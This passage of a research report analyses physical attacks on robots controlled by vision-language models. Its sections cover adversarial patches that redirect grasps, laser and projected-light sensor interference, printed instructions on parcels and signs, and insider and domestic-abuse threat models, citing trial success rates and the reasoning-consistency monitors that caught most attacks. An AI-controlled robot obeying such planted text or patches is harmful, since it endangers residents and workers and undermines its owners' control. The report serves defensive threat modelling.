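$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here $\hat{p} = 1/3$ and $n = 15$, which gives 0.367 ± 0.216, or about 15% to 58%. The trials show that the attack can work on a physical robot and that success was probably not a rare accident in that laboratory. They can't show whether it works one time in six or more than half the time. The interval also covers only chance variation between similar trials, so it says nothing about a different kitchen, camera or printer. The nine failures out of nine in the UPA-RFAS robot trials have the same limits.

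Even the low end of the interval could matter to a household. If a patch stayed on the table for ten requests and had an independent 15% chance of causing an error on each, the chance of at least one error would be about 80%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and someone might investigate after the first strange movement.

The researchers also made larger patches to serve as tablecloths, with objects standing on them. One version succeeded in 19 of 50 trials (38%, with an interval of 26% to 52%). A second version, designed to look like an ordinary picture, succeeded in 17 of 50 (34%, with an interval of 22% to 48%). The difference of two trials is well within chance, so the camouflage may not have made the attack any less effective.

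The tablecloths had about six times the area of the uncovered patch, which left much more of the pattern visible between the objects, so the higher rate (38% against 33%) doesn't show that objects on the patch make no difference. The simulated tests are better evidence about covering because the patch stayed the same size. In those tests, even a small object in the middle could defeat the attack on GraspVLA. The researchers also demonstrated the tablecloth under different lighting and with rearranged objects, but gave no success rates for those conditions.

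### When simulation underestimates an attack

Printed patterns usually work less well in a real room than in the simulator, but some attacks work better. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues studied attackers who interfere directly with the sensors. Six of the methods disturb the camera with lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals or ultrasound, and two others attack the microphone. The attacker needs equipment near the robot but no knowledge of its model.

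The researchers modeled each kind of interference from recordings and published descriptions, and added it to camera images in a simulator. They then tested real interference on a robot arm that picked up blocks. The table shows task success rates for two models. The simulated figures are averages over four families of tasks at the strongest setting, and each robot figure comes from ten trials.

| Interference | $\pi_0$, simulated | $\pi_0$, robot | $\pi_0$-fast, simulated | $\pi_0$-fast, robot |
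|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 | 86% | 10 of 10 |
| Projected light | 91% | 1 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 93% | 6 of 10 | 84% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 0 of 10 |

The physical and simulated conclusions, which the paper describes as strongly aligned, differ sharply for these two models. Projected light had almost no effect in simulation, but the real robot nearly always failed under it. Ten trials are enough to establish a drop from ten successes to none or one, although the fall to six could be chance. Adapting the models to the real arm with only an hour of recorded movements may have left them less robust than the versions in the simulator, which could explain the mismatch. A robot that passes a simulated test could therefore still be vulnerable in the building where it works.

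### Making a robot fail and making it do a chosen thing

The interference caused dropped objects, collisions, wrong grasps and erratic movements, but the attacker didn't choose which of these happened. Published success rates often count this kind of disruption together with control, where the attacker chooses what the robot does.

| Physical test | What counts as success | Kind of goal | Result |
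|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP, uncovered patch | Robot picks up the knife instead of the carrot | Control | 5 of 15 |
| TRAP, tablecloths | Same | Control | 19 of 50 and 17 of 50 |
| Viewpoint-consistent objects | Gripper comes within 10 cm of the decoy | Partial control | 50% to 73%, 30 trials per object and setting |
| Tex3D objects | Robot fails its task | Disruption | About 67%, 100 trials per task |
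| Phantom Menace, projected light on $\pi_0$ | Robot fails its task | Disruption | 9 of 10 |

Readers can't tell from the word "targeted" which kind of goal a paper measured. Chen and colleagues report an average of 90.5% for the targeted version of their attack on OpenVLA in simulation, but that figure is again the share of tasks that failed. They also show that the model's movements came close to the ones they had chosen, which is evidence of some control over individual movements but doesn't show how often the robot finished a task the attacker chose.

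Controlling a robot usually takes a stronger attack than stopping it. Huang and colleagues tested patches of different sizes on a robot run by a model called MolmoAct. With a small patch, the robot mostly followed the user's instructions. With a somewhat larger one it hardly moved, and it switched to the attacker's task only when the patch was larger still. An attacker who tries to control a robot and fails may therefore just stop it.

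Control also depends on details that the attacker may not know. A patch designed on one version of MolmoAct succeeded in 48% of runs on that version and 18% on another. For a model called InstructVLA, rewording the user's request cut the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 25.1%. When requests named objects in the scene, a single patch designed to produce the same action for every request worked in 0.7% to 25.0% of runs, depending on the model.

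When an attack takes control of a robot through its reasoning, the reasoning no longer matches the request, which can also help a monitor detect the attack. Huang and colleagues built simple checks that compare the two. The checks rejected 87% to 93% of attacks, but they also flagged 13% to 23% of normal runs, which might be too many for a household. The patches were not designed to evade the checks, so an attacker who tried to evade them might do better.

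### What movement does to an error

Errors can compound as a robot moves, but a new view can also correct them. The total error depends largely on whether successive errors point the same way. Thirty errors of one centimetre in the same direction move a gripper 30 centimetres off course. If their directions are random, the typical total is about 5.5 centimetres, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

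The simulated decoy used by Lee and colleagues produced consistent errors. The gripper reached the decoy in 61.6% of runs when it started 25 to 36 centimetres away and in 97.4% when it started 69 to 80 centimetres away, even though the average error in each movement was about a third smaller at the longer distance. A longer approach gives small errors more time to add up, and each movement towards the decoy also keeps it in the camera's view.

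The same team tried a texture meant only to make the robot's movements wrong, in no particular direction. The robot failed in just 15.2% of runs. It often turned away from the textured object, lost sight of it and went back to its task. This kind of recovery needs a moving camera, because a fixed one would keep the object in view and the disturbance could continue until someone removed the object.

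In eight of the 15 trials with TRAP's uncovered patch, the patch changed the robot's reasoning at some point but the robot didn't complete the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues explain that large arm movements produced images unlike those used to design the patch, and that the model sometimes drew its target box around the patch itself. They don't report how many of these runs ended with the carrot, and a robot that reaches for the tablecloth still isn't safe, even if it isn't doing what the attacker wanted.

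The robot also has to recover before it does something it can't undo. A home robot reaching towards the wrong bowl, for example, can still change course until it drops the bowl. In simulations, Chen and colleagues raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 82.1% to 88.1% by designing the attack mainly around moments when the view changed quickly, such as the grasp.

None of these trials tested a robot that drives around a building and keeps a record of what it has seen. A warehouse robot might pass a misleading sign in a few seconds and then correct its error when it sees an ordinary aisle. But if its planner has already recorded the aisle as blocked, the robot may keep avoiding it long after the sign is out of view.

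## Strangers and visitors who can leave something in view

In the trials on real robots, the researchers put the object where they wanted it, watched the result and tried again. A stranger has only brief or indirect access to the robot's surroundings, doesn't know which model it runs and gets few chances to repeat an attempt. They can write a note or print a pattern that somebody else designed, but they can't test either on the target first.

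| Person | Time near the robot | What they can learn beforehand | Chance to try again | Who could identify them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest or tradesperson in a home | Minutes to an evening | The robot's brand and part of its routine | Only if the household invites them back | The household |
| Delivery worker at a home | Under a minute, usually at the door | Very little | On later rounds | The courier's records |
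| Driver or contractor on a warehouse floor | Minutes to hours, often with an escort | Which robots pass the places they visit | On later jobs | Sign-in records and site cameras |
| Sender of a parcel or labelled goods | None | Only what is public | Yes, by sending more | Postal or seller records |

A guest gets the best view of the robot but is the easiest to identify. A delivery worker barely sees it, but the household may carry the delivered box straight into the kitchen. In a warehouse, a driver could put up a notice in the loading bay, where staff are used to seeing notices they didn't write.

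All of these attackers have difficulty choosing where to put a patch. In the OAPA experiments, the patch was far less effective against the surrogate model when the team moved it away from the object the robot had to handle, and a visitor seldom knows which object that will be.

### Parcels and labelled goods

Warehouses exist to receive parcels, so a parcel passes the gate, the sign-in desk and the fence. Several people may control what appears on its surfaces. Someone who posts a single parcel chooses everything on the outside except the courier's label. A supplier or marketplace seller also designs the product's own box, which may sit on a shelf for months in front of a picking arm's cameras. Many warehouses move goods into their own totes, which removes the outer carton but not the product box. A customer who returns goods can also write on the packaging, though a worker will often open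 and inspect a return before reshelving it.

Most of the machines that handle a parcel read only its barcode. A scanner turns the bars into a number, and a database uses it to look up the destination. A sentence printed beside the barcode doesn't change the number. When a supplier's goods arrive, staff or scanners can check them against a list the supplier sent in advance, and some sites also weigh them. If the barcode is damaged, software may read the printed address instead, but that software only extracts addresses and can't follow instructions. A barcode might carry data that exploits a bug in the warehouse's software, but that would be an ordinary software attack.

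The sender's text can therefore affect a robot only where a vision-language model (VLM) also processes images of the packaging. A site might use a VLM to choose which carton to unload next, to look for damage or to pick items from a shelf. Robot makers seldom disclose whether they use VLMs for these tasks. Even where they do use one, the camera may capture only one or two sides of the box, for a few seconds.

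Sending more parcels helps less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the warehouse uses a VLM that reads packaging. If it does, each parcel has a 3% chance of changing what a robot does. One parcel then has a 0.3% chance of working. If 100 parcels were independent attempts, the chance that at least one worked would be 26%. But they all go to the same warehouse, and if it has no such model they all fail, so the correct figure is

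$$0.10 \times \big(1 - 0.97^{100}\big) \approx 9.5\%.$$

Sending more parcels cannot raise it above 10%. The sender also can't see what happens inside the warehouse, so they can't tell whether the label was badly worded or nothing there read it.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a parcel or a label on goods to mislead a robot's VLM. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a warehouse that found a carton in the wrong place would probably record a sorting error and move the carton. Still, senders have little reason to try, since someone who wants goods to go astray can stick on a wrong barcode, which scanners will read reliably.

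Homes have fewer of these checks, and a robot that unpacks the shopping has to read packaging to learn what belongs in the fridge. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated home, printed words often made a robot fetch the wrong object. A hostile sender would have to know that a household owned a robot, or send packages to thousands of homes, most of which don't have one. A company that sells groceries already gets its packaging into those homes, and it might have a commercial reason to print text that influences robots, for example to make them reorder its product. This motive is speculative, but it doesn't depend on a grudge against a particular household.

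### What people have done to robots in public

How strangers treat robots is much better documented on streets. The machines there are mainly driverless taxis, delivery robots and security robots, so the record is better evidence of people's motives and methods than of the weaknesses of home and warehouse robots.

The case closest to an attack on perception took place in San Francisco in the summer of 2023, when an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise taxis. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people who checked that a car was empty, set a cone on it and left on electric bikes. The car flashed its lights and did not move. The group had done this dozens of times over a few months.

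The activists who used orange cones to stop robotaxis in San Francisco wanted to keep Waymo and Cruise from expanding, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). One member told KSL TV that they wanted regulators to listen to the people affected, while Waymo called the protest vandalism (*San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*). The cones stopped individual cars, but California's regulator still voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

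NPR, the US radio network whose report KQED republished, asked both companies why the cones worked, but neither answered. According to the local news site Mission Local, the cars treat a cone as a sign of an emergency. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) suggests that cones can also stop the cars by blocking their cameras. If Mission Local is right, the software recognised the cone correctly but treated a prank as a road closure, much as a VLM can treat a stranger's note as an order. If the cone merely blocked the view, any object of the same size would have worked.

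In 2017, an animal shelter in San Francisco rented a wheeled security robot to patrol the pavement outside, and critics accused the shelter of using it to drive away homeless people. Within a week, people had put a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors, according to The Verge's *Animal shelter faces backlash after using robot to scare off homeless people* (2017). Their motives are unknown. The shelter stopped using the robot, but Morris (2017), in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*, attributes the decision to public pressure, including hundreds of messages that incited violence and vandalism against the shelter.

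People have also attacked delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles pounding one and a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement, and their video, captioned with a line about protecting the world from AI, drew nearly 2.5 million views. Tipping a robot over is an effective way to stop it because it can't stand up again without help.

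In Philadelphia, a 78-year-old retired professor stood in front of delivery robots. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports that each encounter delayed the robot by a few minutes, and that police arrested the professor on 14 October 2026. Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026) reports that the professor was protesting against automation and job losses.

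Police in Denver believe that one man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times since the company launched there in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the man sometimes trapped the cars first with a Toyota and traffic cones. Waymo had to take the cars out of service and spend up to $2,000 on cleaning. The Toyota belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. Tangermann therefore suspects a grudge about work, but nobody has confirmed the motive.

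None of these accounts mentions a computed pattern or a printed instruction. People blocked the machines, covered them, hit them or pushed them over, and only the cone may have worked because of what it signifies. But news reports are more likely to cover interference that bystanders can see and film. If a printed sign had sent a robot the wrong way, the owner might have taken it for a software fault, in which case the public would not have heard about it.

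### Why strangers would choose crude methods

These cases support an argument that strangers will rarely bother with adversarial patches or carefully worded signs, because they mostly want to stop a robot, damage it or attract attention. The reported motives fit this, since nobody needed a robot to perform a particular action. But street protesters want an audience, while someone with a grudge against one household, or a thief in a warehouse, may want a specific and quiet result.

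Crude methods also stop a robot at least as well as printed notes do. A tarpaulin over a camera blocks its view whatever model the robot uses, and a robot lying on its face can't drive. Printed notes failed in most trials on the sorting table, and safeguards that might catch a misreading don't prevent someone from tipping over a light robot. However, crude methods hardly work at all for making a robot do what an attacker wants.

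The argument also assumes that crude methods take less preparation. Anyone can put a cone on a car in seconds, and the flashing lights show at once that it has worked. But Safe Street Rebel did practise. By the time Mission Local joined the group, on its fourth night out in a week, members could spot a driverless car from 60 feet away. They were learning to find the cars rather than fool them, but a group that patient could also have tried printed signs on passing taxis until one worked. The assumption is stronger indoors, because a dinner guest has only one evening with one robot, while strangers on a street meet many similar machines.

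The weakest premise is that crude methods carry little extra risk. Police in Denver had photographs, video and the registration of the man's car, but prosecutors said they didn't believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage. Officials were still looking for a way to stop him. The professor in Philadelphia caused a delay of minutes and was taken into custody. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police in Los Angeles also arrested a man accused of attacking a Waymo car in July 2026, after a bystander filmed the incident. Indoors, the owner has a short list of suspects and is likely to ask each of them what happened.

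How much this risk matters depends on what the attacker has to lose. Let $G$ be the value of the goal to the attacker, $p$ the chance of achieving it, $q$ the chance of being caught and $L$ the cost of being caught. Leaving aside preparation, the attacker gains on average

$$pG - qL.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that pushing a robot over has a 95% chance of success and a 30% chance of being caught, while a printed sign has a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught. Let $G$ be the attacker's gain from success and $L$ the loss from being caught. The sign is a better choice than pushing only if $0.30G - 0.05L$ is greater than $0.95G - 0.30L$, which means that $L$ must be more than 2.6 times $G$. A protester who welcomes the publicity of an arrest is far below that threshold. A contractor who would lose a large account over a few minutes' disruption is far above it and would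 most likely do nothing.

Crude interference can also be dangerous. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandals left a passenger in a Waymo car helpless and in grave danger. Shoving a home robot while it carries a hot pan could injure a bystander more easily than causing it to misread a sign.

### When a sign would suit a stranger better

One reason to leave an object instead of pushing the robot is that the harm can happen after the visitor has gone. A guest could leave a card on the counter and be back in their own home when the robot clears up. If something valuable ended up in the bin, the household would probably blame the robot. But a guest who only wants to break a bowl can drop it and apologise, which is just as deniable and far more reliable.

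A delivery driver might want to slow down a warehouse without being there when it happens. A false safety notice could stay in place longer than a box left in the aisle, because staff who think the notice is genuine will leave it up. But the notice is also more incriminating if staff become suspicious, because it couldn't be explained as an accident the way a box could.

A stranger could also show a sign to a robot they cannot reach, by holding it up to a kitchen window or to the plexiglass around a humanoid. The sign would have to be large enough for the robot to read through the glass, and any safeguards around the robot would still apply. In a home, this would probably confuse the robot and make a neighbour suspicious.

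A stranger's strongest reason to use a sign is needing the robot's help. A thief can't force a robot to hand over a parcel or open a door from the inside, but a robot that obeys written instructions might do both. If it also obeys any voice, a visitor can ask aloud instead of using a sign. Accepting such requests only from authorised people would stop both the written and the spoken attacks.

A robot's stored video can make it harder to deny leaving a sign. The sign works only if the robot's camera captures it, so if the video is stored, the owner has a picture of the sign and perhaps of the person who left it. With a cruder method, such as throwing a tarpaulin over the robot from behind, the attacker may not appear in the video.

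### Posters, shirts and other accidents

A robot can encounter misleading text or patterns even when there is no attacker. A visitor's T-shirt may have a slogan that reads as an order, a child's bedroom door may have a "keep out" poster, and a carton on a shelf may show a lifelike photograph of its contents. In a small example from Chang and colleagues, a phrase in a piece of artwork made their robot arm refuse a legitimate request.

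Ordinary surroundings can cause driverless cars to make serious errors, either by overreacting or by failing to react. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who studied open-source driving data, told NPR that everyday objects on the road can make a car halt abruptly or swerve, partly because developers program the cars to be very cautious. Cars can also miss hazards despite this caution. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in 2026 after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

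Accidents may well outnumber attacks by strangers, because robots see a lot of print that nobody designed with them in mind. If a warehouse robot passed 500 different labels, posters and shirts a day, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of misleading it, it would make nearly two errors a year. Few warehouses would expect strangers to try to fool their robots that often. Both the count and the probability are invented, and the real error rate could be far lower.

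An attacker could also learn of a weakness from an accident. If someone posted a video of a home robot freezing in front of a particular shirt, anyone could buy the shirt and wear it without looking suspicious. An owner who keeps the camera image from every unexplained stop has a good chance of finding the cause, even without knowing whether it was deliberate.

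## Co-workers and household members with regular access

Partners and colleagues see the robot every day, whereas a visitor may have only one evening with it, and their presence in the room raises no questions. They can learn which counter it clears first and how it reacts to something unusual. If a sign meant to mislead the robot fails, they can change the wording and try again the next week, and they can often take the sign down before anyone looks for it.

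Repetition makes a weak attack much more useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt has a 30% chance of working and a 5% chance that someone notices it. Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%,$$

while the chance that someone notices at least one is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. A person who learns from each failure could do better still. But as with parcels, repetition doesn't help if the robot ignores all written instructions.

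People with regular access have less need to attack a robot's perception. A warehouse worker can press the emergency stop or leave a pallet in the aisle. A household member can usually tell the robot what to do, and anyone with access to the owner's account can change the robot's settings.

### What a sign adds to a command

Someone who can already give the robot orders has little reason to mislead its cameras unless they want to hide that they gave the order. An app may record who gave each command and when, but a card with written instructions on the counter creates no such record. If the robot follows the card and throws away a passport, the household may blame the robot. Written instructions could also help someone who lacks permission to give a particular order, such as a lodger without an account or a picker whose robots take jobs only from the warehouse's management system.

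The robot's stored images may still show the card. A warehouse worker probably can't delete them, but the account holder at home may be able to.

Even when a robot records a command, the person who gave it can deny meaning harm, because ordinary commands have innocent explanations. Vice describes one of the first convictions involving smart-home technology, in May 2018. The defendant admitted connecting remotely to the home's control system, but said he did so only to switch lights on or off or adjust the television's volume. The dispute was over what he had done and why. The court convicted him of stalking and harassment, and the harassment conviction survived an appeal. Someone who told a robot to tidy away some letters could explain the command just as easily.

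An abuser has no need to avoid a command record that nobody else can see. If everyone in the home could see who gave each command, signs could become more attractive, because the abuser could use one to instruct the robot without being named in the record, unless the robot also recorded what it had read before it acted.

### Sabotage and shortcuts at work

Some of the clearest evidence of staff sabotaging robots comes from hospitals. In MIT Technology Review's *Robo-Sabotage Is Surprisingly Common* (2015), Matt Beane, then a doctoral student at MIT, describes watching staff at three hospitals work with semi-autonomous delivery robots. Some workers kicked the robots, hit them with a baseball bat or stabbed their "faces" with pens. Much of the sabotage was quieter, with workers hiding robots in the basement, moving them off their planned routes, obscuring their sensors, walking slowly in front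 of them or avoiding using them.

Obscuring a sensor comes closest to an attack on perception, but it blinds the robot rather than making it see something false. A worker who wants to delay a robot gains very little from printing a false hazard notice, because walking slowly in front of the robot has much the same effect, leaves no object or logged command behind, and is easy to deny.

Workers and managers linked the sabotage to a continuing dispute about fair work for fair pay. When people in similar delivery jobs quit, the hospitals didn't replace them. Almost any disruption would have expressed this grievance, so the saboteurs didn't need to make the robot do anything in particular. Managers at all three hospitals noticed the sabotage soon after the robots arrived, but Beane doesn't say how often it happened, and the managers may have missed the subtler cases.

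Warehouse specialists also expect sabotage. The warehouse robot maker Locus Robotics (2022) names "dishonest, or disgruntled associates" among the groups behind most security risks. MIT's *The Warehouses of the Future Bring New Supply Chain Risks* (2025), which draws on more than 40 experts, lists technology sabotage among five major disruptions to highly automated sites. These are judgements about what to prepare for, so they can't show how often workers sabotage robots.

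A dishonest worker might want a less noticeable and more specific result than a protester, such as a tote of phones going to an unwatched table. Carrying the tote there would be more reliable, but it would put the worker on camera with the goods. This kind of theft is probably the most plausible use of a misleading sign in a warehouse, but it requires a robot that reads signs and changes its destination in response.

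Moore (2026), in *How business management can detect and prevent employee-driven sabotage*, argues from a warehouse fire in Ontario that employee sabotage nearly always follows visible warning signs. Even if this is true, the signs may be poor predictors. Suppose 50 of a warehouse's 1,000 workers are openly angry about their conditions, and one of them later sabotages a robot. Then 49 of the 50 workers who showed the warning sign did nothing wrong. The signs are a better reason to deal with complaints, which Moore also recommends, than to draw up a list of suspects.

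Workers may also interfere with a robot to get their work done faster. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) describes an investigation of internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. The investigators said quotas had risen because robots work quickly, and people got hurt trying to keep up. The higher injury rate at robotic warehouses is only a correlation, and Amazon disputed how the investigators classified serious injuries. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) similarly describes automation as shifting risks rather than removing them.

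If a worker under pressure to meet a quota found that a certain card made the robot skip a slow check, they might leave the card up and tell colleagues. The robot would make the same error as in an attack. The shortcut would probably appear at several workstations, mostly on busy shifts, and workers might not bother to hide it. Dismissing one worker would leave both the quota and the robot's weakness in place.

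Workers who are allowed inside a machine's working area can also lose the protection of some of its safeguards. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker troubleshooting a laser in February 2019 entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robot arm then struck the worker, causing a serious internal injury. A door interlock detects only whether the door is closed, so it does not protect someone who has closed the door from inside. A perception error would be more dangerous during this kind of work than in an aisle where the scanner is active.

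### Narrowing the list of suspects

Cameras and sign-in records rarely identify an insider after one incident, because many people had a reason to be there. Repeated incidents narrow the list of suspects. Suppose 100 people work in a warehouse and each is present for half the shifts, at random. After one incident, about 50 innocent people are suspects. After five incidents on different shifts, only about three of them will have been present every time. With real rotas the list shrinks more slowly, because the same people tend to work together.

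Comparing incident records with the rota can help identify a worker who is attacking a robot, but only if someone realises that the incidents are connected. Staff who blame each one on a software fault will not make the comparison. A run of real faults could also make an innocent worker look guilty, so investigators should check the robot's images before the rota.

Insiders usually have more to lose than public protesters. Sottile reports that the retired professor who blocked delivery robots in Philadelphia told the press she would do it again. A warehouse worker caught doing so could lose a job and a reference, though that risk may not deter someone whose temporary contract is about to end. Moore advises employers to observe and support contract and temporary staff through the same systems they use for everyone else.

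### Unequal control at home

At home, the person most able to misuse a robot may be its owner. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) argue in *Threat Me Right* that existing threat modelling methods focus on technical systems and are less suited to threats between people. Their post *Human HARMS* lists the five kinds of harm in their alternative: harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. Slupska (2021) likewise uses a smart lock to shift threat modelling away from risks to systems and towards risks to people. An owner who makes a robot follow a frightened partner around the house hasn't broken into anything, so a threat model that covers only intruders would miss the abuse.

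In *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) studied how people use internet-connected devices to abuse others. They collected 70,399 web pages from 25,000 Google searches and examined a sample of 320 by hand, of which 162 were relevant. About three-quarters of those 162 mentioned intimate partners as targets, and fewer mentioned relatives, roommates or hired workers such as nannies.

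The team sorted the methods into four groups. An abuser might hide a device, use one they should no longer have access to, or exploit a secondary feature of a device they own. In the fourth group, which the researchers call "intended use", the abuser owns the device and uses it for its main purpose, such as using a thermostat to make a home unbearably cold. This abuse is particularly hard to prevent because the device is working as designed and the abuser is authorized to use it.

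Many smart devices require a single administrator account, which can give one person control over everyone else. In ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*, the researcher Leonie Tanczer notes that the buyer may install a device in a shared home without their partner's agreement. Even if the device is very secure, the buyer could stop the partner from using its protective features. A robot with the same kind of account would let its administrator move a camera around and, in some designs, handle objects.

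Technology-enabled abuse is common. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a briefing from Australia's online safety regulator, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 adults in which 51% had experienced some form of it. Of those, 37% (about 19% of the whole sample) said it had happened in a current or former intimate relationship. These figures cover all technology, including phones and social media. Brodie's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals to the specialist team at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. Greater awareness may explain some of the rise.

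There is much less evidence about robots. None of the 32 types of device that Stephenson and colleagues identified is a household robot. In *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, Winkle and Mulvihill (2024) propose a typology of abuse that might involve robots. According to *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), the typology includes a robot that acts or spies on the abuser's behalf, and an abuser who damages a robot the victim cherishes.

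*Man Wins $16,000 Proving Wife's Affair* (Alston, 2026) reports that a court in Taiwan sentenced a husband to five months in prison in August 2026 for recording his wife without her consent through a robot vacuum cleaner's camera. The court held that marriage does not override a spouse's right to privacy. The husband did not need to mislead the robot because, according to TechSpot, he had switched it on through its ordinary app, intending to talk to his wife.

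Abusers generally have little reason to do the extra work of computing a patch. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) argues that smart-home technology already lets them do harm with less effort and risk than older methods. They would lose much of that convenience by using a patch, and it might not work.

Deniability matters more in some forms of psychological abuse. Stephenson and colleagues found one example in which an abuser could change the code on a front door, persuade the victim that they had forgotten it, and change it again the next day. A home robot that kept putting someone's keys or medicine in the wrong place could have the same effect. The abuser could instruct the robot through its app, or with a sign it would read if they had no account or feared that the app would keep a record. They could then blame the robot or the victim's memory.

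Survivors often tell Refuge that they feel "paranoid" at home but can't say how someone is misusing the technology. Brodie warns that dismissing their concerns adds to their isolation. Someone who reports that a robot keeps moving their things shouldn't have to explain how someone is misusing it before they are taken seriously.

### Children, older people and dependence on a robot

Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009), in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, tested three robots that they bought in 2008. Most of the attackers they considered would connect from outside through a network, and they didn't discuss abuse by a partner. But anyone in the line of sight of one of the robots, the RoboSapien V2, could control it with a shop-bought remote, and the robot couldn't distinguish a parent from a guest.

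In one experiment, a RoboSapien picked up a set of keys and held them in front of another robot's camera, as a step towards copying them. Neither robot could have done this alone. The operator could work from a distance only if an infrared repeater was already in the room. A person with regular access could put one there for an outsider.

Denning and colleagues list children, older people, people with impairments, guests and pets among those a household robot may affect. In a busy home, people may not notice that an attacker has moved a robot. A warning sound may not alert someone with impaired hearing, and unexpected speech from a robot could confuse a person with dementia.

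The researchers also point out that a robot can harm people by failing to do something essential, such as dispensing medicine or helping an impaired person move. In such cases, stopping is not a safe response. A false sign that delays a warehouse tote by an hour is a nuisance, but the same delay in helping someone move could leave them stuck in bed. Anyone who can reach the robot's off switch could cause the same delay without using a sign.

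### Deceived, coerced or playing

The person who puts a misleading object in front of a robot may not be the one who wants the harm. An outsider could give a resident a card and say it helps set up the robot. A former partner could pressure someone still in the home to put one up. A child might write the robot a silly order and tape it to the fridge. The robot's images could look the same in each case, so they can't show who intended what.

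No robot case supports the first two possibilities, but there are similar cases involving other devices. Stephenson and colleagues describe abusers hiding recording devices in children's toys. If the parents share custody, the child can carry the device into a home that the abuser can't enter. A printed object could arrive the same way, through no fault of the child. eSafety describes a text-based attack in which researchers sent "poisoned" calendar invitations that later made smart devices switch off lights and move blinds, whether or not the recipient wanted this.

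If someone was coerced into putting up a sign, particular care is needed because confronting them could put them in more danger. If a child wrote the instruction in play, the remedy is a robot that doesn't take new tasks from writing on the fridge. Makers can't assume that the account holder is an adult, since the Spykee, one of the robots that Denning and colleagues tested, was a toy meant for children to administer themselves.

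### Protections against someone entitled to be there

Locks, passwords and fences mostly keep outsiders out, so they do little against someone who belongs in the building. Homes and warehouses differ in what other protections they have against such a person.

| | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Managers, colleagues and often cameras | Often nobody, or only the abuser |
| Logs | Usually under the employer's control | Often under the account holder's control, if they exist |
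| People most at risk | Maintenance workers and others close to the machines | Children, older or disabled people, abused partners |
| Independent stops | Scanners, barriers and emergency stops | Bumpers, soft bodies and off switches; other functions mostly undisclosed |
| Leaving | Possible, but may cost a worker their income | May be dangerous or impossible |

Physical limits are the most reliable protection because they work regardless of who gave the order or why. A limit on force protects a person from the robot's owner as well as from a stranger, as long as the owner can't switch the limit off. In a warehouse, the employer can require a second person to approve any change to a safety setting, but few homes have a second person whom an abuser couldn't pressure. Physical limits also don't prevent spying or stop a robot from hiding someone's medicine without using force.

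Accepting new tasks only from an authorised account would stop most written instructions. But if an abuser held the only account, no one else could direct the robot, and a disabled resident who had been using spoken requests could lose its help. Each adult therefore needs access that another resident can't remove. Stephenson and colleagues warn that access controls can become tools of abuse. For instance, a rule that people must be near a device to operate it could stop remote harassment, but whoever sets the rules could also use them to lock a partner out.

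Records help only if the person at risk can read them. Stephenson and colleagues found that Google's Nest thermostat recorded who had made each change but kept the history for only 10 days, while Philips Hue lights had no easily accessible log. eSafety says that many smart devices also lack a clear list of who has access or a signal that a sensor is on. A robot could log that it had read a note and changed its plan, without saving a picture of the kitchen. An abuser could use even that record to work out when someone was at home, so makers should record no more than they need.

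Everyone in the building should be able to stop the robot from moving, even if they don't have an account. If a resident depends on it for care, stopping it should also alert someone the resident has chosen. Residents also need a way to cover its camera. A covered camera may be a sign of sabotage in a warehouse, but at home it may mean a frightened person is protecting their privacy. An automatic alert to the account holder could then be dangerous. eSafety warns that an abusive person's behaviour may get worse if they learn the victim is seeking help.

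Before selling a robot, its maker could do "abusability testing", eSafety's term for measuring how easily an abuser could misuse a product. The tests should cover an attacker who owns the robot, knows the password and lives with the victim. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, 2023) also recommends training the advocates who support survivors, since they may be the first to hear that something is wrong.

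## Remote attackers who can watch through the robot's camera

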